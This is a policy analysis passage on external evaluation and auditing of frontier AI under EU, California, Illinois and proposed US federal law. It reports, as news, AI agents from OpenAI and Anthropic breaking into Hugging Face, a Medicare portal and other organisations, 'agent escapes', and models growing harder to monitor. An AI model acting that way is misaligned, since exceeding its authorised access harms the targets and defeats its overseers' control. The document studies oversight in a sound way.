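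It couldn't keep a model available in Britain either. Al Carns, a member of parliament, said that British hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. The American directive covered every foreign national, which as written included the British officials who had helped test the model.

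## The European Union: a public regulator that relies on outside evaluators

Like Britain, the European Union doesn't approve AI models before release. Its regulator, the AI Office, is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act of 2024 against developers of general-purpose models. The office can demand a developer's records, test a model itself and, in serious cases, order the model withdrawn from the European market.

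The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the developer must then notify the Commission. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act states these duties in general terms. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) supply the details in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. As of April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the whole Code, and xAI as a signatory of only the safety and security chapter. It doesn't list Meta or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which must still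 obey the Act but have to show their compliance in some other way.

Under the Code, the developer makes most of the judgements. It divides each risk into tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which risks it will accept and with what safeguards. It tests the model against these tiers and may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The Code requires the developer to justify its limits but doesn't set a maximum risk, so two developers could reach opposite decisions about the same model and both comply.

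### When outsiders must test a model

A developer that follows the Code carries out a full risk assessment before releasing a model, and repeats it if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. The developer's own staff must test the model for each systemic risk and, with two exceptions, so must qualified independent evaluators.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on that risk. The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or have passed the developer's full assessment, with a report delivered to the AI Office. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The exception doesn't apply if the developer foresees a materially different way for the new model to cause harm,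 or knows of any other difference that would materially raise the risk.

The other exception applies if the developer started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't find a qualified evaluator. It can then proceed without an outside evaluator, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer decides whether an exception applies and explains its reasons to the AI Office. Suppose each new version of a model scores 2% higher than the last, and the developer dismisses every increase as minor. After ten new versions the score would be 22% higher, and outside evaluators might not have tested any of those versions before release. The Code doesn't expressly stop a developer from using each version as the reference for the next, though the AI Office could spot the trend by comparing the reports.

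The requirement to use outsiders also has a weaker legal basis than the developer's other duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, points out that the Act's text doesn't mandate third-party evaluations. But Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for the Act, says it obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). If Meta or a Chinese developer disagreed, a court might have to decide.

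The Code requires developers to give evaluators adequate access to the model. This can include its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators should also get relevant training data, past test results, computing power and engineering help. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without permission, which makes it harder to train the model to pass the tests.

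The Code requires much of this access only "as appropriate", so a developer can argue that a particular test doesn't need it. The Code also gives 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, but SecureBio got four days with OpenAI's Astra. The AI Office would have good reason to ask about this, though it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since the 20 days are an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

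After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The similarly-safe exception applies here too. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

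### What the AI Office receives, and when

| What the developer sends | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Its safety framework | Five business days after approving it internally, which it must do within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model and at least two weeks before release |
| A report on the model | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith and gets an interim report without delay |
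| An updated report | Five business days after approving it internally; at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |
| First report of a serious incident | After learning of its model's involvement: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Final report of a serious incident | 60 days after resolving it |

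The AI Office may therefore first read about a model when the public is already using it. Even in 1938, the FDA could object to a drug before it went on sale.

The model report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding those risks, and any available reports from the outside evaluators. An honest developer therefore can't report only the tests that the model passed.

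The developer must also send at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If one answer in a hundred is dangerous, there is only about a 5% chance that five samples will include a dangerous one. The AI Office can ask for more, but it would need about 300 for a 95% chance, and someone would have to read them.

As in China, the deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer learns of it. The five-day limit could have required OpenAI to report the Medicare break-in in August, but it may not have counted as a serious breach under the Code because the damage was small and outside Europe.

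### Powers to check the developer's claims

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It can formally request documents and other information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's account, explains that a developer can be fined for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

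The AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information isn't enough or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and the developer has to give them access to the model. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which took effect on 10 August, sets detailed rules on that access and on choosing the experts.

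A Scientific Panel of up to 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. A majority of the panel can issue an alert about a dangerous model, and a third can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. The AI Office can refuse such a request, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales, withdraw the model, or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. If breaking the rules would earn it an extra €300 million, even that fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of having to pay was above 20%.

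An order to stop selling a model could cost more than a fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

The AI Office has also opened an anonymous channel for employees and contractors to report violations. Boeing's delegates had no such direct channel to the FAA. Companies that build products on another developer's model can also complain to the AI Office, which gives it a source of information besides the developer.

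Using these powers takes expertise. Before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Outside experts can help with a particular investigation, but the AI Office still needs staff who know what to ask them.

### From requests to a possible investigation

The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety and about twenty got questions about copyright and training data. The AI Office also sent guidance on how to conduct outside evaluations, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć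 nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

The safety questions covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and raised the possibility of recalling models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

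OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during security tests. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which considered them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The AI Office sent both companies more questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She also said the companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents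 were doing.

KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* (2026) reports that the Commission received the two companies' replies on 24 November. In December, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission had not announced any fine or restriction.

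Any case may depend on whether the Act covers testing. The law exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers say this means the Commission can't act on the break-ins. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce risks from the development of a model with systemic risk, as well as from its sale and use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office would have much less control over a dangerous internal model than over a public one.

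### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The EU requires a certificate before some products can be sold. The maker of a risky medical device, for example, must get one from a notified body, which it chooses and pays. Notified bodies are usually private organisations that a national government has authorised to assess products. The AI Act also uses them for some high-risk AI systems, including certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices, but lets developers assess most other high-risk systems themselves. The rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for those built into regulated products. General-purpose models don't need a notified body's certificate.

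Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants, deceived its notified body for years. The notified body, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland, certified PIP's quality system and reviewed the design file for the implants. It made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and didn't test finished implants or examine PIP's business records.

PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone but filled most of its implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. Before inspections, employees hid the containers and documents that would have revealed this. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. A French court later sentenced the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

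PIP's purchase records could have shown that it was buying too little approved silicone for the number of implants it made. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV Rheinland should have checked them. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or examine business records, but had to act if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. The court left compensation to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim.

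In France, a court in Toulon held the notified body, TÜV Rheinland, liable in 2013. An appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest court ordered a new hearing in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent. Women in France could therefore seek compensation because it hadn't checked carefully enough, even though it had met its duties as the German courts understood them.

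The EU changed the inspection rules in the meantime. In 2013 the Commission recommended unannounced visits at least once every three years. The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires at least one every five years, as well as regular audits and tests of sample products. For the riskiest devices, inspectors must also check, where appropriate, that the amount of material a company bought matches the number of devices it made.

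The AI Office could similarly compare a developer's use of computing power with the training runs and tests it reports. Uuk reports that in November 2026 several campaign groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify computing use and evaluation results, because the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves.

### A fund to choose and pay the evaluators

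Under the Code, the developer picks its independent evaluators and has to explain its choice. It can also pay them, despite the evidence from Gujarat that auditors are too lenient when they are paid by the companies they audit. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors.

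Koivula and Tlaie's model for AI is the group of German inspection organisations that includes TÜV Rheinland. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded the first of these organisations to inspect boilers. Koivula and Tlaie want to create trusted assessors for AI before a disaster. The PIP case suggests that such organisations also need the power and willingness to look for fraud.

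Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For a leading company, that would be an estimated $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. At the prices in Brundage and colleagues' scale, $10 million would buy at least sixteen AAL-1 audits, or a few years of a more demanding AAL-3 audit.

An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit would set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve testing methods. Assessors would move to another company after a fixed period and could use a protected channel to report attempts to interfere with their work. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, could provide the initial funding.

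Paying assessors from a shared fund would remove the most direct conflict of interest, since an assessor couldn't lose its next contract by displeasing one developer. But the fund would still depend on developers as a group. If contributions were voluntary, companies could threaten to stop paying when they disliked the results. A compulsory levy would prevent that, and a public body could then appoint the people who run the fund.

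Other conflicts would remain. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors may hold shares in AI companies or hope to work for them later. As in Gujarat, someone would also need to check the assessors' accuracy.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company may report little capital spending, even if it trains a very powerful model. Basing contributions on the computing power used for training would avoid this problem, but the fund would have to verify the figures.

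The fund also couldn't force a developer to open its records. Koivula and Tlaie say assessors need enough access to do their work, and suggest encrypted analysis and secure test environments to protect trade secrets and model weights. They also recognise that cooperation between competitors could raise antitrust concerns, which independent management is meant to reduce.

In the longer term they want formal accreditation, insurance discounts for companies that undergo credible assessments, and liability laws that make developers pay for harm. They concede that AI is harder to insure than cars because one failure could affect many countries at once. An insurer can spread the cost of unrelated car crashes across its customers, but it might not survive claims from thousands of companies that relied on the same faulty model.

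## California, Illinois and Congress: private auditors under public rules

In the European system, a government authorises a private body such as TÜV Rheinland, and the manufacturer then chooses and pays it. American legislators are building a similar system for frontier AI. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California followed in September with two laws about who may act as an AI auditor. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the federal government license private assessors to judge whether the largest developers have made their models safe enough.

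### A market for regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments can't hire enough experts, or write technical rules fast enough, to keep up with AI. Their alternative works like this:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
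2. Private companies and nonprofits apply for licences to act as regulators, and have to persuade the government that their methods will achieve the outcome.
3. Every developer must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

Besides auditing their clients, these private regulators would write the detailed rules and make clients follow them. Competition gives them a reason to find cheaper and better methods, but also to go easy on clients, so the scheme depends on the government noticing when a regulator's clients miss the target.

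That is feasible for car accidents, which happen every day, but much harder for catastrophes. Suppose the government will tolerate one catastrophe in every thousand years of a developer's operation, and a careless regulator has three clients, each with ten times that risk. The chance that any of them causes a catastrophe in the next ten years is only 26%, so the regulator would probably keep its licence. To catch it sooner, the government would have to judge the regulator's methods, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was supposed to spare the government from needing.

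### How California's bill lost its legal shield

In 2025 Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, proposed SB 813, a bill under which the state's Attorney General would designate private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the developer could use the certificate as a defence in court against any claim except one of intentional misconduct, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

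Each certifier would have written its own plan for judging developers and audited its own independence from the industry. The Attorney General could reject a plan but not modify it. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, thought only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify.

The committee warned that immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear the loss. In the earlier worked example, a developer holds back a model it knows is unsafe only if releasing it would cost more than it earns. Lawsuits are a large part of that cost, so the certificate's legal protection would have made the developer less cautious. It would also have made a favourable report much more valuable, giving the developer a stronger reason to look for a lenient certifier. But a voluntary scheme has to offer developers something, and legal protection was the main attraction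 of this one.

Legislators removed the liability shield in stages, according to the official digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In one version, a court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The next version dropped the liability clause, renamed the certifiers independent verification organizations (IVOs), and put them under a new state commission.

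By June 2026 the commission's main task was to write two standards for AI systems, a minimum for obeying state law and an advanced one for IVOs to apply. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for health care, finance, transport and cybersecurity, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators then removed the commission too and gave a reduced set of tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency. The Senate approved the final text 37 to 0 on 30 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September.

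### What California enacted

The law is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an IVO. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the tests they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO that consider factors such as conflicts of interest, misleading reports and cybersecurity lapses.

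An IVO may charge the developer it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out direct payment for a favorable result, but an IVO can still be lenient in the hope of another contract.

No developer in California has to hire an IVO, and the law states that an audit isn't a condition of developing or deploying AI. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't have to report what it found in any particular model.

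A small part of the legal shield remains, which gives developers a modest reason to volunteer for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that someone performed an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause doesn't mention passing the audit, so a developer could cite one that went badly, though the victim's lawyers would presumably ask to see the report.

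The companion law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered AI audit without registering, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must pay an annual fee and give each client a signed report. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

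AB 1405 also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a client during its audit. An earlier version would have barred them from joining the client for 12 months afterwards. That version would have caused trouble in a field where a few companies employ most of the experts. But the shorter ban still lets a developer reward a lenient auditor with a well-paid job after the audit.

Newsom also assembled a group of experts to report in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. He asked them whether California should require evaluators inside the companies that develop the most powerful systems, and whether the state, which had already decided to register auditors, should set standards for an adequate AI audit.

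Creating a registry and setting qualifications first could help build the profession that a later law requiring audits would rely on. In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules of conduct. Several California bills would have required audits, including an early version of the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, but none had become law with that requirement intact by July 2026.

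### Illinois: compulsory audits against the developer's own promises

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Act.

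The Act covers developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and make large general-purpose models. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Once a year the developer hires an auditor to check whether it has complied with the Act.

Unlike an IVO under SB 813, the auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the job. That access could support an AAL-2 audit if both sides read "reasonably necessary" generously. According to the California Assembly committee's account of the Act, the auditor's report must describe any material departures from the Act's requirements, disclose conflicts of interest, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have any real power. The Illinois Attorney General and the state's emergency management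 agency can read the report, and the public gets a summary from the developer.

The weakness is that each developer writes its own framework. Suppose one company promises to withhold any model that gives an amateur a 5% chance of making a pathogen, and another sets its limit at 50%. The first skips a promised test, while the second releases a model at 40% and follows its framework fully. An honest auditor would report a departure only at the first company, so developers have a reason to promise little.

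An annual audit also comes too late to affect most releases. Developers release new models every few months, so an auditor who arrives in January may be examining decisions about a model the company has already replaced. The audit can still reveal that a company ignored its own safety staff or left out a failed test, which might make its managers more careful next time. But it covers only the company's conduct over the year, and Illinois has no one to certify the models themselves.

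### The FRONTIER Act

Two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state laws. The bill divides companies by their figures for the previous three years:

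- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it follows it, much as in Illinois.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on developing AI. It must also retain a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough.

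The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets a standard for safeguards that resembles the approval threshold. A model's safeguards are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

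The bill exempts risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere, unless the other source is a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). Anthropic's main defence in the dispute over Fable 5, that other AI models gave the same results, wouldn't have qualified for this exemption.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its tests and methods for approval. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if models the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a strong reason to document the problems it finds. The government could act before a disaster if a second assessment showed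 that the safeguards were inadequate, but somebody would have to carry out that assessment, and the Under Secretary would need staff able to judge it.

The IVO's reports would go to the Commerce Department and to any state attorney general who requested them. A bad report wouldn't by itself stop a release. The Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. In June the government forced Fable 5 off the market without saying what standard it had failed to meet. Under this bill, the Secretary would have a legal test to apply and an assessor's report to cite.

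A developer that broke the transparency and reporting rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A single violation lasting four months could therefore cost about $120 million, which is small compared with the earnings of a model that makes $1 billion in that time.

The bill would also override state laws that impose auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on AI developers. If Congress passed it before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. In September, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was calling for a committee vote. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by then.

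| | California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Illinois (SB 315) | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Signed; SB 813 takes effect in January 2027, registry due by January 2029 | Signed; takes effect in January 2027, audits from January 2028 | Bill in Congress |
| Is an audit compulsory? | No | Yes, every year | Yes; every year for large developers, plus an IVO for very large ones |
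| How does an auditor qualify? | By registering with a state agency, which can also designate it an IVO | By following generally accepted auditing standards | An IVO needs a federal licence; a yearly auditor needs proven competence |
| Who hires and pays? | The developer | The developer | The developer hires both, and may pay the yearly auditor |
| What can the auditor see? | Whatever the two sides agree | Everything reasonably necessary | An IVO gets unredacted material |
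| What does the auditor judge? | AI risks, or controls needed to obey state law | Whether the developer complied with the Act and its own framework | Yearly auditor: compliance with the framework. IVO: whether the safeguards are adequate |
| Who sees the result? | The client | Two state bodies; the public sees a summary | The Commerce Department and state attorneys general who opt in |
| Does a bad result stop a release? | No | No | Not by itself, but Commerce could suspend the model |

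### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues for separating technical findings from political choices. An assessor might find that a model raises an amateur's chance of making a pathogen from 1% to 3%. Whether the model's benefits justify that increase depends on how people weigh safety against progress, and an engineer has no special authority to make that choice for them.

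Neither enacted law makes the political choice of how much risk to accept. Illinois leaves each developer to set its own limits. California's agency will publish requirements for auditors, but the final version of SB 813 doesn't require it to set a limit for the models. The bill's June version came closer, because the commission's advanced standard would have included criteria for an appropriate level of risk.

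The FRONTIER Act would require benefits to outweigh catastrophic risk, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give a death. Two IVOs could agree that a model is 90% likely to be safe and still disagree about releasing it. An IVO that counts the harm of an unsafe release as four times the benefit of a safe one would approve the model, while one that counts it as twenty times the benefit would refuse. The developer can hire the IVO that would approve. The bill would require the Under Secretary to write minimum requirements for assessments, and the Under Secretary could prevent this by fixing the weights in them.

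### Will auditors compete to be lenient?

Fathom praised the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing IVOs, which Fathom expects will improve their methods as the science advances. A critic, Scholl, argues that auditors will compete on leniency instead. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compared the arrangement with bond ratings before 2008, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted.

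Some evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator who wrote AB 1405, that they are careful about what they say so that developers will give them access again, according to Jefferson Public Radio. They worried about access as well as money. A bond rater can work from a company's public accounts, but an AI evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill may have nothing to evaluate. Siegel-Singh wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Like the shared fund proposed in Europe, the pool wouldn't guarantee access.

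More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September proposing a partial remedy. They want evaluators to control what they publish and to disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want each company to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. An evaluator who left out a serious problem would then risk a rival reporting it. This works only if all the groups can publish, because a company that received their reports privately could choose the most favorable one.

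The enacted laws only partly address the leniency argument. California forbids fees that depend on the result and can strike off a dishonest auditor. Illinois gives auditors access and makes them disclose conflicts of interest to officials who can read the whole report. But in both states the developer chooses the auditor and can replace it with a more agreeable one. Neither state has adopted random assignment, central payment or repeat checks, which the Gujarat experiment combined.

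The FRONTIER Act would add the threat of losing a licence, which is stronger than anything in the state laws. But the Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke one if only a handful of organisations can do the work.

### What makes an assessment worth having

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, supports outside assessment in principle but doubts that a legal requirement is enough. Its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* warns that it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. In guidelines for policymakers, Matt O'Shaughnessy and CDT colleagues add that a proper assessment needs a wide range of specialists, in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health, and should also look at the incentives inside the company.

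Illinois partly addresses the last of these, because its auditors must examine whether the people responsible for safety have the power to act. California requires its agency to consider whether an IVO has "sufficient technical expertise", and will have to decide how many kinds of expertise that covers. An IVO with excellent knowledge of biology could be unable to judge whether a model would break into a computer.

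O'Shaughnessy also thinks organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it, which can make it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, worries that companies will volunteer for tests for show, to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent that.

The Illinois Act will test both views. An auditor could meet its duties by checking documents against a list, and a developer could prefer such an auditor. But a company that wants to hide something has no reason to volunteer for a thorough audit, and California can't require it to undergo one. O'Shaughnessy's point therefore supports strict audit requirements more than voluntary audits.

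Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators share their results so that others can judge their work. California does not require IVOs to publish anything about individual models, and Illinois requires only that the developer publish a summary, so other evaluators will have little chance to spot a careless audit in either state.

### Letting an insurer decide

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for relying on insurers. An insurer that covers a developer's liability loses money if it underestimates a risk, whereas a careless auditor loses only some future business. The insurer can charge a reckless developer more, demand better safeguards, or refuse cover. If the law required insurance before deployment, insurers would in effect be the certifiers, because a developer that none of them would cover couldn't release its model.

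Car insurance is the usual precedent. American insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. It usually buys the cars from dealers, so manufacturers can't choose which ones it tests. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which only the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all from luxury or near-luxury brands, eight got one of the two lowest ratings. Manufacturers later redesigned their cars to do better.

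The institute can't stop a sale, but it has influence because buyers care about its ratings. It can be strict because the insurers who fund it save money when cars are safer. A similar institute for AI could buy access to public models as an ordinary customer, but that access would be only black-box, and it couldn't buy models that developers kept for themselves.

Insurers know a great deal about car crashes because they pay for so many, but they have no comparable record of AI catastrophes. Suppose a policy pays $1 billion after a catastrophe. The fair annual premium is $100,000 if the chance of a catastrophe is one in 10,000 a year, and $10 million if it is one in 100. Without a claims history to estimate the chance from, an insurer might charge the higher premium or exclude catastrophes from the policy.

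The losses could also exceed any cover an insurer would sell. If a model had a 0.1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm, the expected harm would be $100 million a year, but an insurer whose policy paid at most $1 billion would expect to pay only $1 million. An audit that halved the risk would cut the expected harm by $50 million a year and the insurer's expected payout by $500,000. Since even a basic AAL-1 audit can cost up to $600,000, the insurer might not bother. It would take more care over the frequent, moderate losses that it would have to pay in full.

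Under a 1957 American law, each nuclear plant carries private insurance, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more, all the reactor operators share the extra cost, up to a total of about $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has to decide who pays. A similar arrangement for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its competitors' safety, though with so few companies the pool would be small. To judge the risk, the companies would need to see one another's secrets or trust a shared inspector to do it.

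Insurance also depends on liability. If victims can't trace the harm to the model or can't win in court, an insurer has little to pay and so little reason to investigate. The first version of SB 813 would have weakened that reason further, because a developer with a certificate would have faced few claims to insure against. The enacted version leaves liability in place, so insurers could still become a useful second check. They could start by offering lower premiums to developers who let an IVO examine them. For the largest risks, the public would still need a certifier that cares about harm above the policy limit.

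### Models that never leave the company

An insurer has some reason to ask about a developer's internal models, because it may have to pay if one of them breaks into somebody's computers. A regulator can find it harder to ask, because many frontier AI rules apply only to models above a certain size, and only the developer may know the size of an unreleased model. The regulator needs to know the size to tell whether its rules apply, but the developer may have no duty to disclose it unless the rules apply.

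A model can become subject to the FRONTIER Act without outsiders knowing. The Act covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold for systemic risk, and counts later training as well as the original run so that developers can't avoid the rules by splitting the work. Suppose a company trains a model with 0.8 × 10^26 calculations, then uses another 0.3 × 10^26 over the following months to make it better at hacking. The model crosses the threshold during the second stage, with no launch or announcement to alert anyone. Once a model is public, outsiders can at least estimate its size from its price, speed and abilities.

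Lawmakers have tried to cover models that developers use internally. Illinois will require large developers to send its emergency management agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from these models, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). These developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer's framework to explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. But the bill defines "deploy" as making a model available to others, so any duty that begins with deployment would not apply to a model used only internally.

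The state will depend on the developer for what goes into these summaries. A developer can leave out a model by mistake or because it judged the model harmless, and an official who doesn't know the model exists can't ask about it. OpenAI's internal agent broke into the Medicare portal in June 2026, and the company took almost two months to notice, so an honest summary sent in July could have omitted the break-in.

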